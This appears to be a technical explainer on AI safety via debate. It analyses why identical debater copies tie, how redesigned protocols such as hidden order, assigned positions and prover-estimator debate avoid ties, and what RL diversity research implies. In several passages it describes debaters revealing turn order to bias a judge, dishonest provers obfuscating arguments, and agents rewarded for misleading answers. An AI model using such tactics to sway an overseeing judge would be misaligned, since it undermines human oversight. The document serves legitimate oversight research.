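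Experiments on hard problems suggest that an ordinary entropy bonus helps little. Qu and colleagues added one, along with a penalty for moving away from the original model, and trained on problems that the model could rarely or never solve. The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts was about the same as without the bonus. The model's choice of words became increasingly random, and training never recovered. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that other researchers got strong results both with and without entropy bonuses, and concludes that the value of a bonus depends heavily on context.

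### How far Demski's concession reaches

Shah pointed out that Demski had overlooked importance sampling, and proposed the entropy bonus as another simple trick. Demski agreed. He said he had forgotten the earlier suggestion while writing and that it seemed likely that "some version of this would work", though neither of them specified a version.

The concession is reasonable for the first of Demski's three worries, that the right answer may be too rare. If the model begins with varied answers, an early entropy bonus can keep them available. If a second model or a higher temperature can produce the right answer, importance sampling can bring it into debates without thousands of redraws. Neither method helps if no available sampler can find the right answer. Importance sampling also partly addresses the second worry, that most departures from the usual answer are worse, because a sampler that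 includes Bali canputit in as many debates as Antarctica.

The third worry was that the model might not yet be able to defend the right answer. Correct importance weights preserve the sign of the margin, so more disagreements would still train the model away from that answer. Dropping the weights would make this happen faster. At most, an entropy bonus can stop the decline before the answer disappears.

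Unlike redrawing alone, importance sampling lets designers apply the weight of 0.0198 to the update for the opening answers while training the arguments at full strength. The model then practises defending the right answer in every debate, while the probability of giving that answer changes about 50 times more slowly than without the weight. This gives the model time to learn a good defence before it stops giving the right answer, provided the judge can recognise one.

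## Changing the rules so that debaters need not disagree by chance

Redrawing, importance sampling and entropy bonuses keep the symmetric game and change which answers enter it. Designers can also change the game by giving the debaters different jobs or different questions, so that a debate can be informative even when both copies would have given the same answer. Several of these designs come from the 2020 thread, where Demski listed alternatives after Shah had suggested redrawing. All of them make ties rare or impossible, but most don't solve the related problem that the model may hardly ever propose the right answer.

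### Hiding who answered first

In this design, one debater answers, then the other hears that answer and chooses a different one, which lets them avoid a tie. The judge sees both answers without learning which came first, so it cannot favour a debater for having answered first. Demski thought this "mostly solves my problem".

As with one-sided redraws, his remaining worry was that the debaters might reveal the order themselves. Even weak evidence of the order matters. Suppose the first answer is better in 95% of debates and the judge knows this. A judge who has no clue about the order starts at 50% for each answer. If Alice makes the judge 80% sure that she went first, the judge's belief in her answer rises to 77% before anyone has discussed its merits. If she proves that she went first, it rises to 95%, and Bob again needs evidence of more than 19 to 1.

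Letting the debaters inspect each other's activations would give Alice her proof and defeat a design that depends on keeping the order secret, though designers might want to allow it for transparency.

Removing ties also doesn't by itself make the answers improve faster, a limitation that Demski did not discuss. Take the question with one right and one wrong answer, where the model opens with the right one 1% of the time and the margin is 0.5. The second debater has to give the other answer, so every debate compares right with wrong. But in 99% of debates the first debater opens with the wrong answer, and because the model is nearly certain of that answer, a loss raises the log-odds of the right one by only 0.001 with a step size of 0.1. Opening with the right answer can move the log-odds by about 0.1, but happens in only one debate in 100. The average gain is about 0.001 per debate, the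 same as in a symmetric debate where most pairs tie. Reaching even odds would still take more than 1,000 debates.

The second debater gives the right answer far more often, but it samples that answer from a different distribution, one conditioned on the opponent's answer. Winning with Bali against Alaska teaches the model to say Bali when an opponent has said Alaska. Because the same model weights produce its opening answers, some of this may carry over to them, though we can't work out how much from the arithmetic. Designers could apply the second debater's reward to π(Bali|q), but this would be importance sampling, which raises the same questions about importance weights.

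The design does give the model practice at defending the right answer in every debate. On an open question, a second debater that hears "Alaska" also knows which answer it has to beat, and may find a better one than it would have alone. Late in training, however, the first answer is usually the best one, so the second debater practises defending a worse one.

### Four agents and a secret coin

Kosoy worried that a judge who always sees good answers might stop examining them. In response, she suggested a more elaborate way to keep the secret, in which some agents answer and others argue. First, a coin toss makes one of the agents A1 and A2 the *proponent* and the other the *opponent*. Only A1 and A2 see the result. They each give an answer and then leave the debate. Agent B1 then argues for A1's answer, and agent B2 argues for A2's.

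At the end, the judge states a probability p₁ that A1's answer is correct and a probability p₂ that A2's is. The proponent receives the probability of its own answer, and the opponent receives minus that same probability. B1 receives p₁ − p₂, and B2 receives p₂ − p₁. If A1 answers Bali, A2 answers Alaska, and the judge settles on p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.3, the rewards are:

| Agent | If A1 is the proponent | If A2 is the proponent |
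|---|---|---|
| A1, who answered Bali | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| A2, who answered Alaska | −0.8 | 0.3 |
| B1, who argues for Bali | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2, who argues for Alaska | −0.5 | −0.5 |

These two probabilities add up to more than one, which makes sense only if both destinations could count as correct.

The opponent's reward does not depend on how believable its own answer is. In the first column, A2 would receive −0.8 whether the judge gave Alaska 30% or 3%. A2 gains only if its answer helps B2 undermine Bali. Copying Bali would be a poor choice for A2, because B1 and B2 would then defend the same answer. Any argument against that answer would lower both probabilities, so neither debater would gain from making one, and the proponent would keep its 0.8.

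The result of the coin toss changes each agent's reward, so training preserves the difference between the two roles, whereas it removes the influence of the random noise that Demski expected a network to ignore, because that noise doesn't affect which answer earns more. However, Kosoy has A1 and A2 answer in the same round. If the opponent can't hear the proponent's answer, it can avoid a tie only by learning what the proponent usually says.

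B1 and B2 may examine each other's internals but not those of A1 and A2, so neither can prove which answer came from the proponent. Kosoy concluded that the judge "ostensibly" remains unbiased. However, B1 might still be able to infer the source. An answer that an agent chose to damage another one may look different from one chosen because it seemed right, and B1 could learn to point this out. If all four agents were copies of one network, B1 would also have a good idea of what an opponent tends to say.

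Because of the secrecy, nobody in the debate may inspect the two agents that choose the answers, even though the user will rely on those answers after training. The user also has to make sure that the model answers as a proponent, because training rewards it for misleading answers when it plays the other role.

### Assigning the positions

The simplest way to prevent ties is to tell each debater what to defend. The two answers then always differ, and the judge has no reason to trust one side more than the other. Kosoy had always pictured debate this way, with one agent arguing for "yes" and the other for "no", and found it strange that anyone would have the first debater tell the truth and the second lie. Demski agreed that assigned positions would largely remove his concern.

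Most experiments with language models use this design. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2024) gives a typical set of rules. Each question has two possible answers. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, each receive a different answer and defend it over three rounds. They may speak simultaneously, in which case each sees only the earlier rounds, or in turn, in which case Bob also sees Alice's latest argument. A judge model then reads the transcript and picks an answer.

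One debater always has to defend a falsehood when exactly one answer is right. Elasky and Nakasako object because they don't want to train models to argue deliberately for wrong positions. If the right answer wins 75% of debates, the other 25% reinforce arguments that misled the judge. Demski noted that it also no longer makes sense to ask whether the debaters tell the truth at equilibrium, since they have no choice. The question becomes whether a debate of a given length usually exposes the false claim.

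Assigning the answers also stops training the model on which answer to give. The policy gradient adjusts the probability of the text the model writes, and an assigned answer is part of the prompt. The debaters may become much better at arguing for Bali while π(Bali|q) stays at 1%, except for side effects of the shared weights. A user would then have to run a debate for every question and read the verdict.

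Designers could use the verdicts to train the model's answers in a separate step. If the right answer wins each debate 75% of the time, and the verdicts are independent, the majority verdict of nine debates is correct about 95% of the time. Supervised training on that verdict can begin before the model has produced the right answer itself, so nine debates would replace more than 1,000 symmetric ones. However, verdicts from one judge on one question are unlikely to be independent, and if the judge finds the wrong answer more convincing, holding more debates makes a wrong label more likely.

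This shortcut works only if the right answer is on the list. With four options and random assignment, three of the six possible pairs contain the right answer, so half of the debates are between two wrong answers. With ten options, 80% of the debates are. Kenton and colleagues avoided this by reducing each multiple-choice question to the correct answer and one wrong answer chosen at random. This required an answer key, which designers who need debate would not have.

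Another difficulty, which Demski credits to Misha Yagudin, is that the best reply to a binary question is often "it depends" or "both are wrong". A debater who must defend "yes" or "no" can't give that reply. For example, the answer to "Should the traveller go to Bali?" may be different in July and January. A debater who can answer freely can point this out, which may be the most useful response to a badly framed question. Demski expected that debaters limited to two options would spend their time on what the question means.

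### Giving each side its own question

Scott Garrabrant proposed that the debaters need not discuss the same question at all. Demski described a simplified version and warned that he might be leaving out ideas that mattered to Garrabrant, whose reasons for the proposal were different from his own. Designers sample two assertions, A and B, which may be completely unrelated. Four players then take these roles:

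- A defender makes the case for A.
- A critic attacks the case for A.
- A second defender makes the case for B.
- A second critic attacks the case for B.

The defender of A and the critic of B form one team, and the defender of B and the critic of A form the other. The judge decides which team did better. Each team therefore builds one argument and attacks another, as in OpenAI's early 2020 rules. A tie would require sampling the same assertion twice, which is very unlikely. Demski thought the proposal completely resolved his concern.

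This game trains the model to defend claims rather than answer questions. To get an answer from it after training, the user asks it to defend a claim about its own defence. For advice on building a rocket, the claim could be that the user will build one by following the first suggestion in the defence. For a weather forecast, it could be that the model will convince the user that the first answer it mentions is the best one. The model can defend such a claim well only by putting a good answer in its defence.

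If training includes claims like these, the answer is again something the model writes, so the verdict can change that answer's probability. But the model still has to come up with the right answer, and if it suggests Bali in only 1% of its defences, training will have few chances to reward Bali. If training doesn't include such claims, the design relies on skill at ordinary claims carrying over to these unusual ones.

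Unrelated claims can also make the verdict much less informative. Suppose one team defends Bali as the best destination while the other defends the claim that there are eight primes up to 20. The second claim is true and easy to check, so its team will nearly always win. If a team defending Bali wins 10% of such debates and a team defending Alaska wins 5%, their average rewards are −0.8 and −0.9, a difference of 0.1. In a direct debate between the two destinations with a margin of 0.5, the difference would be 1. Subtracting the average reward for each question would remove the disadvantage of a hard topic, but the difference between the answers would remain small. Designers could pair topics of similar difficulty if they had a way to identify them.

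Shah agreed that debate's safety argument still holds under this change. The argument depends on two equally matched players with an incentive to find flaws in each other's reasoning, which Garrabrant's game provides. But Shah still thought that sharing a question made the two answers easier to compare, even after Demski had explained how hard that can be.

Kosoy found the idea interesting but did not think it solved the problem of a biased judge. In a yes-or-no debate with assigned sides, the judge knows that one side is wrong. When the assertions are unrelated, both may be true, and a judge who has seen many good arguments may start to trust both teams. Designers could keep the judge alert by sampling false assertions too, but then a team would have to defend them, as happens when positions are assigned.

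### One side chooses and the other opposes

Kenton and colleagues introduced *open debate*, a compromise between free and assigned positions. One debater, the *protagonist*, chooses the answer it prefers, and the other, the *antagonist*, gets the opposing answer. A tie is impossible, and the protagonist's answer still comes from the model, so a verdict could train the model. Kenton and colleagues consider this closer to how designers would use debate in alignment training.

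Their own version involved no new debates and no training. They asked the debater model each question directly, then went back to their existing debates with assigned positions and labelled as protagonist whichever debater had argued for the model's preferred answer. The judge had therefore read an ordinary assigned debate, with nothing to show which side the model would have chosen. In actual training, designers would have to deliberately hide from the judge which debater was the protagonist, or the judge could simply favour that debater.

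The incentive to do so would be strong. The protagonist's choice was correct for 88% of questions about an article, 84% of questions without one, and 71% of questions that included an image. A judge who always sided with the protagonist would be right just as often without reading the debate. The antagonist therefore had to defend a wrong answer in 71% to 88% of the debates, a share that rises as the model improves.

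On a two-option question, open debate trains the protagonist's answers in exactly the same way that answering in turn trains the first debater's answers, so training starts just as slowly if the model rarely chooses the right option. On an open-ended question, the rule also has to define "the opposing answer". If the protagonist chooses Bali, the antagonist could defend a specific alternative, which somebody would have to pick, or argue only that Bali is a bad choice.

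Kenton and colleagues suggest another version for future research, in which both debaters choose freely and may pick the same answer. They think it might improve the judge's accuracy, but it would also bring back ties.

### Proposing and criticising

If the antagonist only has to argue that Bali is a bad choice, it doesn't need an answer of its own. This is *proposer-critic debate*, in which one model proposes an answer, another assesses or attacks it, and the judge decides whether to accept the proposal. In Elasky and Nakasako's version, which they call single-proposer debate, the judge reads one solution and then an exchange between the proposer and the critic.

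*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with software. The first debater writes a large change to a program. The second reviews it and claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first traces the function step by step to show that the value is correct. The second replies that one step relies on a library that doesn't behave as claimed. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second answers that the production system uses a different version of the library. A human judge can check the version number without understanding the rest of the code.

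A symmetric debate on the same task would require a second large program, and the judge would have to compare the two. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend giving debaters different roles on open-ended tasks, partly because someone has to propose a solution before anyone can discuss it. They observe that in much of the earlier experimental work, the debaters had the same role and differed only in who spoke first.

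In a proposer-critic debate, the judge decides whether one answer is good enough, rather than which of two answers is better. This helps when the model's usual answer is bad. When two debaters both answer Alaska, their updates cancel. A judge in a proposer-critic debate can reject Alaska even if nobody has proposed a better answer, and the rejection makes Alaska less likely. The design does worse when every proposal is acceptable. If Bali and Hawaii both pass, they earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor the better one unless the judge gives graded scores.

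The design also needs a rule for what the critic does when the proposal is right. A critic that must always attack will sometimes have to argue against a right answer, so this still trains a model to defend falsehoods. *When does debate help a weak judge?* includes a version in which the critic may agree or disagree with the proposal. But a critic that is a copy of the proposer may share its misconception and approve a wrong answer, just as two symmetric debaters would both have given it. Designers who let the critic agree therefore have to reward it for assessing the proposal correctly, and without an answer key they must rely on the judge to decide whether it did.

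### Varied proposals are still necessary

Proposer-critic debate does not require two debaters to differ, but training still needs different proposals for the same question. Many training methods for language models sample a group of outputs and compare each one's reward with the group's average. If the right answer has a probability of 1% and each group contains eight proposals, the chance that all eight are wrong is 0.99⁸, or about 92%, and such a group provides no comparison between right and wrong answers.

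Changing the rules hardly alters how often eight answers contain a useful comparison. If the eight were paired off in four symmetric debates, each pair would tie with a probability of about 98%, so all four would tie about 92% of the time. A group would need 69 proposals to have an even chance of including the right one.

The rewards may still differ within a group of identical answers. If the judge randomly accepts the wrong answer in 25% of debates, eight verdicts on that answer will all agree only about 10% of the time. The other 90% of these groups will produce a gradient, but it will reflect differences in wording, arguments and luck. Designers who monitor only the variation in rewards would think that training was working.

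Training can avoid the comparison within the group by using a fixed baseline, so that every rejection counts against the rejected answer. But the lost probability goes mostly to the other answers the model already favours. If the model answers Alaska 90% of the time, Antarctica 9% and Bali 1%, one rejection of Alaska with a step size of 0.1 lowers Alaska's logit by 0.01 and raises Antarctica's by 0.009 and Bali's by 0.001. The model therefore tends to try its second most common answer next, whether or not it is good. Repeated rejections can eventually lead the model to Bali, but this could take a long time if many wrong answers are more common than the right one.

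The remedies from symmetric debate still apply to the proposer. An entropy bonus can keep its proposals varied, and a higher temperature or a second model can supply unusual ones. Unusual proposals are simpler to test here, because the judge can evaluate one without waiting for the other copy to give a different answer. Reinforcing an answer from outside the policy raises the same weighting issues as importance sampling.

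### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues take the separation of roles further. In *prover-estimator debate*, a prover called Alice answers a yes-or-no question and breaks her argument into smaller claims. An estimator called Bob only assigns probabilities and never offers an answer or an argument.

The protocol was designed to deal with *obfuscated arguments*, in which a dishonest debater splits an easy question into claims that are too hard to check. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A fast test can show that the number isn't prime without finding its factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Both debaters know that she must be wrong about some range, but neither can find which one. If the rules require Bob to point to the false claim, he will probably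 lose.

In prover-estimator debate, Bob doesn't have to find the false claim. If exactly one of the ten claims is false and he doesn't know which, he gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice must then pick a claim on which Bob's probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. She can't find the factor either, so she will usually pick a true claim, where his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points.

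The debate proceeds as follows:

1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. A random draw turns Bob's probability into yes or no, and Alice receives a small reward if the result matches her answer.
3. Alice states whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, about right or too low. She then divides the claim into subclaims.
4. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
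5. Alice gains if these new probabilities contradict Bob's previous estimate in the direction she predicted, and loses if they contradict it in the other direction. Bob's reward is the negative of hers.
6. Alice picks one subclaim, and the process repeats until a human judge can settle the last claim directly.

Suppose Bob gives a claim a 90% chance and Alice says this is too high. If Bob's estimates for the subclaims imply only 60%, Alice's average reward is 0.3 before scaling. The rules multiply the reward by a larger factor in each successive round, so what Bob gains by misleading everyone early can't offset what he loses when he is caught later.

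A tie in the usual sense can't occur, because Bob gives no answer. The protocol rewards Alice when Bob's estimate agrees with her answer, and if she tells the truth and Bob estimates honestly, this is her only reward. Agreement therefore counts in favor of the answer, whereas in a symmetric debate it cancels out.

The protocol rules out some correct arguments because it requires *stability*, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims can't much affect the conclusion. If every subclaim's probability is off by at most ε, the chance of getting the conclusion wrong must be at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number. Suppose two thirds of studies show that a drug works. A quarter of these would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. In a proof with 100 steps that all have to be correct, ρ is 100. Bob can say that each step is 99% likely to be correct and also that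 exactly one of them is wrong, in which case the proof has no chance of being correct.

If an argument is not stable, Alice may lose even though she is right, but a dishonest Alice still can't win on average against a good estimator. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this tradeoff because they would rather reject a true answer than reward a false one. The way an earlier version of their paper defined stability caused an error in its main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects.

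The theorem concerns an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob plays his best response to it. Alice then answers nearly all questions correctly, assuming, among other things, that some available version of her knows the right answers and can answer every subclaim. To approximate this equilibrium in training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover. They don't show how a prover that initially gives the right answer 1% of the time would reach the equilibrium.

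That prover would get a weak signal because the opening reward is small and the prover rarely gives the right answer. The opening reward is (1/ρ)^(d+1), where d sets the depth of the debate. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, it is 1/256. If Bob gives the right answer a 90% chance, Alice's expected opening reward is higher by 0.8/256 when she gives that answer. Multiplying by p(1 − p), as before, gives an expected gradient of about 0.00003 from this reward. Designers could scale up all the rewards, but this would also magnify the noise from later rounds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that a useful signal takes a number of debates proportional to ρᵈ, or 64 in this example before constant factors. In ordinary recursive debate with ten subclaims per round, where the opponent can only guess which one to challenge, the corresponding figure is 1,000. The estimate is based on how often debates expose errors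 and excludes the time a prover may need to find a rare right answer.

### How the designs compare

| Design | Why ties are rare or impossible | What it gives up | Can training still miss a rare right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in turn, order hidden | The second debater hears the first answer and avoids it | The second debater may have to defend a worse answer, and the debaters may reveal the order | Yes, although the second debater may find it |
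| Four agents and a secret coin | The opponent loses by copying the proponent | The opponent learns to give misleading answers, and the arguing agents can't inspect the answering ones | Yes |
| Assigned positions | Designers choose both answers | One side defends a falsehood, and the answers need separate training | Only if it is not among the options |
| Different questions | The two claims are unrelated | Direct comparison of answers, and a simple way to ask the model a question | Yes |
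| Open debate | The antagonist must oppose the protagonist | The antagonist defends a falsehood whenever the protagonist is right | Yes |
| Proposer-critic debate | Only one debater proposes an answer | Direct comparison of acceptable answers, and a critic that must attack good proposals or may approve bad ones | Yes |
| Prover-estimator debate | The estimator gives only probabilities | Arguments that depend on every step, and large rewards for the opening answer | Yes |

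## Evidence from models trained without an opponent

The importance of these remedies depends on how often two copies of a real model agree, and the disagreement rates in the examples so far were invented. Two kinds of research that don't involve debate provide relevant evidence. Some researchers have measured agreement by sampling models repeatedly and counting matching answers. Others train models on problems with checkable answers, where the learning signal also disappears if every sampled answer earns the same reward, and have tested ways to avoid this.

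### How often real answers match

The simplest measurement is in *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), which gave 105 language models 96 short prompts. Nearly all were requests for one member of a category, such as a tree or a tool, and one was a request for any English word. Each model normally answered each prompt eight times. The answers were single words, so a program could count matches without judging whether two answers meant the same thing. Oak made up 95% of the answers about trees, and "serendipity" made up 46% of the answers to the request for any word.

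We can use these shares to calculate the disagreement rate, which is the chance that two answers drawn at random from the pool differ. If 95% of answers are oak, the rate is about 10%, however the other 5% are divided. For the free choice of a word, it is about 78%. In the median category, the most common answer takes 58%, so the rate is between 49% and 66%, depending on how the remaining answers are divided.

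Two debaters are copies of one model, whereas these pairs come from the whole pool. Mixing models can't bring disagreement below the average rate between copies of the same model, so a typical model's copies should disagree no more often than these pairs do. Models differ widely, though. One version of DeepSeek, v3-0324, gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories, while its descendant v3.2 did so in only seven. Even eight identical answers don't prove that copies would always tie. A model that gives its most common answer 90% of the time and a single alternative otherwise will give eight identical answers in 43% of attempts, but its copies would still disagree in about 18% of debates.

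Naming a tree doesn't require a debate, but the vacation question also has many acceptable answers. The less common answers matter too, because redrawing would find them. Parikh found that models that avoid the favourite mostly choose the same runner-up. Mustard accounted for 91% of the condiments other than ketchup. If a single model behaved like the pool, redrawing would repeatedly produce debates between ketchup and mustard, and a better third condiment would rarely appear, as with Bali in the earlier example. Asking for unusual answers helped only partly. Among 44 models, asking for an unusual fruit raised the number of distinct answers from four to 12, but 44% of the models' answers were durian.

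Longer answers are harder to compare. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. It compared the responses using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The average similarity between one model's responses to a request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

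Two responses can be similar without agreeing. Two paragraphs about holidays, for example, may resemble each other but recommend different islands. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* by comparing responses that answered the same request with different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs still had similarity scores above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real repetition remains, but the 79% figure can't be treated as a rate of ties.

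Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models and used a language model to label what each compared time to. Of the 617 responses that offered a single metaphor, 85.1% chose a river, so two of these responses picked at random would differ 25% to 28% of the time. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so most creative requests should produce fewer ties.

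### Agreement before reinforcement learning

Demski suspected that two copies might agree from the start of training, before any debate had shown that their answer was good. Some developers publish a version of their model after each stage of training, so Parikh could see when the agreement arises. The table gives the results for one such model, OLMo 3.1 32B. The last column gives 1 − 2^(−H), an upper limit on the probability that two of the model's answers differ, where H is the entropy of its answers in bits.

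| Stage of training | Average entropy of answers, in bits | Highest possible average disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, trained only to continue text | 3.19 | 89% |
| After imitating example responses | 1.35 | 61% |
| After learning from preferences between responses | 1.15 | 55% |
| After reinforcement learning | 1.09 | 53% |

The figures are rough, with 20 samples per prompt, but most of the variety clearly disappears at the imitation stage. Part of this drop comes from the base model learning to answer questions at all. In another model, Tülu 3, reinforcement learning slightly increased the variety. If debate training starts from a finished assistant, the model has already lost much of its variety on prompts like these, and an entropy bonus added at that point would restore it only slowly.

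The base models Parikh tested already preferred the common answer before imitation training. Among the panel's most popular answers to each prompt, they ranked the favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. This preference probably came from internet text, and imitation strengthened it. It has nothing to do with whether the answer would survive a debate.

### Shared mistakes

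Frequent agreement does little harm if the shared answer is right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines how often models agree when they are wrong, using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. In one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both erred chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. In the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choice.

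These are pairs of different models, so the result bears on the proposal to let a second model supply answers that the first rarely gives. If both models are wrong about a question, a debate between them would be a tie in 60% of cases and a contest between two wrong answers in the other 40%. The second model therefore helps only if it sometimes gets the question right. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them, so replacing the second model with a better one might add less variety than its higher accuracy suggests.

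The choice of partner still matters a good deal. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares five sampled answers from each of two models on a set of difficult science questions. Among all pairs of answers in which at least one is wrong, the share with the same wrong answer from both models ranges from 2.1% to 46.5% across the four model pairs the paper illustrates. These percentages look lower than those of Kim and colleagues partly because they include cases in which only one model was wrong.

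Shared errors also affect the judge. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, that model overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. A judge model in a debate reads arguments before deciding, but if it starts with the same misconception as the debaters, the margin on that question may still be negative.

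### What reinforcement learning does to variety

Reinforcement learning can narrow a model's answers further. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that when a 32-billion-parameter language model was trained on mathematics problems with standard methods, its entropy fell quickly and some groups of sampled solutions became nearly identical. Cui and colleagues studied this decline in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025). According to *PEAR*'s (2025) summary of that paper, entropy falls when updates reward outputs that were already likely.

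In a symmetric debate, ties don't concentrate the policy on its usual answer in this way, because the two updates cancel. A win for the usual answer over a rare one does, but this is harmless if the usual answer deserved to win.

Part of the decline in the mathematics training came from clipping, the rule that limits how far an update can move a probability. With the usual setting, training on one batch could raise a word fragment's probability from 1% to at most 1.2%, while a fragment at 90% could rise all the way to 100%. *DAPO* loosened only the upper limit. This raised entropy, and the model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, then rose from 36 to 38. Designers of a debate who used the same algorithm could make the same change, which would let rare winning answers in particular gain probability faster.

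However, entropy over words can be misleading. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) compares models on mathematics benchmarks before and after reinforcement learning. The entropy of their final answers fell in every comparison, but the entropy of their word choices rose in some models and fell in others. A model can therefore vary its reasoning more and still reach the same answer more often. Debate depends on the entropy of the answers, so designers who tracked only word choices could miss a rise in ties.

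Growing agreement is also a poor sign of growing accuracy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models that lost more entropy were also worse calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy less well. More directly, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained a small model by rewarding whichever answer was most common among 16 samples. The vote became steadily more concentrated during training, but the accuracy of the majority answer stayed flat from step 8 to step 20. Shah suggested that training is probably done when nearly all answers match, and this result supports Demski's objection to that. Rewarding the majority answer is an extreme case, though, because it rewards the model for agreeing with itself.

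Models can lose rare right answers even when training rewards only correct ones. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) gave models 256 attempts at each problem. Of the problems that the trained model no longer solved, the base model had solved 91 at least twice and 32 at least five times. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls the general pattern polarisation, in which training pushes the model towards certain success on some problems and makes it less likely to solve others.

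### Updates from other questions

The earlier calculations treated each question separately, so a tie on one question left the model's answers to it unchanged. In a real network, training on other questions changes those answers too. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) measured one effect of this in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*. They trained two models on mathematics problems, counted the distinct answers that appeared over all of training, and compared them with an equal number of samples from the untrained models. The models in training produced fewer distinct answers, even on problems that no sample had yet solved.

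Those unsolved problems had produced no gradient from the rewards, because all their samples had failed equally. The loss of variety must therefore have spread from problems the model could solve. If designers skip a question after a tie and train on others, the copies may become even more likely to agree on the skipped question, so waiting to redraw can lengthen the search for a disagreement.

But correct answers can also spread. Wilson and colleagues found that at practical batch sizes, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. They tested their majority-vote model on 134 hard problems outside its training set. Before training, its most common answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 training steps, its most common answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would explain. Only 4.4% of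 the answers that had been right became wrong.

The estimate that it takes 1,200 debates to raise a right answer from 1% to 50% could be far too high if the question resembles others on which the model is improving. It could be too low for an isolated misconception, because training on other questions may remove the right answer before it appears in any debate. The mathematics experiments show that training on some questions can help or hurt answers to others, but designers can't use them to predict which effect will be larger on a given question.

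### Groups that tie on reward

Most of the experiments on lost training signals use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to a question and compares their rewards. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 20 and the model samples 20, 18, 18 and 15. An answer-checking program gives the first a reward of 1 and the others 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so the right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. Training then makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

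If the samples are instead 18, 18, 15 and 12, all four are wrong and get a reward of 0. Every reward equals the average, so the model does not change. The same happens when all four answers are correct. Both cases are called *zero-variance groups*, and the model learns nothing about the question from the computing used to generate them.

*Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions can Improve LLMs* (2026) gives the chance that every sample in a group gets the same reward as the sum of p^G over the possible rewards, where p is the probability of a reward and G is the number of samples. With two samples, this is one minus the disagreement rate, calculated for rewards instead of answers. If the model is right 1% of the time, a group of four ties about 96% of the time and a group of 16 about 85%.

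These experiments provide limited evidence about debate because answers that receive the same reward can still differ. The checker gives 18, 18, 15 and 12 the same reward because all are wrong, but five of the six possible pairs contain different answers and could become debates. Wilson and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 256 problems. On 92 of the problems, the checker gave all 16 answers the same reward, yet those answers often differed. Counting groups with zero reward variance therefore overstates how often debaters would tie.

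It may still be a fair guide to how often debates would miss the right answer. If every answer in a group is wrong, the corresponding debates can't reward the right one, even if the debaters disagree in all of them.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never gets right, provided that a mixed group appears. Redrawing changes the goal in debate in a similar way.

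### Moving on to other questions

The best-known remedy is *dynamic sampling*, which *DAPO* introduced. The system samples 16 answers to each problem, discards any problem whose answers are all right or all wrong, and draws new problems until the batch is full. In debate, this corresponds to moving on to a new question after a tie.

Adding dynamic sampling raised the average score on AIME 2024 from 42 to 50, the largest gain in a series of improvements that began at 30. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) also credits it with the largest share of the method's advantage over GRPO. But *DAPO* added it last, so the eight points are its effect on a system that already included the other changes. *DAPO* also reports that the number of problems the model answered correctly every time kept rising during training, so filtering became more important as the model improved.

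The gain looks smaller if the discarded answers are counted. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that reported training steps usually include only weight updates, and that there may be several times as many sampling rounds, for example five times as many. *DAPO* reports that training still reached the same performance faster, because the longest answers accounted for most of the generation time in its system and the extra, shorter ones added little. This saving depends on the hardware and the length of the answers.

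Later results are mixed. *LightningRL* (2026), which trains a different kind of language model to be both accurate and fast, filters out groups whose speeds are nearly the same. Without the filter, training was slower, levelled off at a lower reward and eventually collapsed. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) concludes that dynamic sampling raises computing costs substantially and doesn't guarantee better results. It also says filtering could damage a policy that is already good, because if training leaves out correct answers, updates driven by worse ones may make the correct answers less likely on other questions. Skipping debate questions on which the copies agree carries the same risk, since it also skips questions they have learned well.

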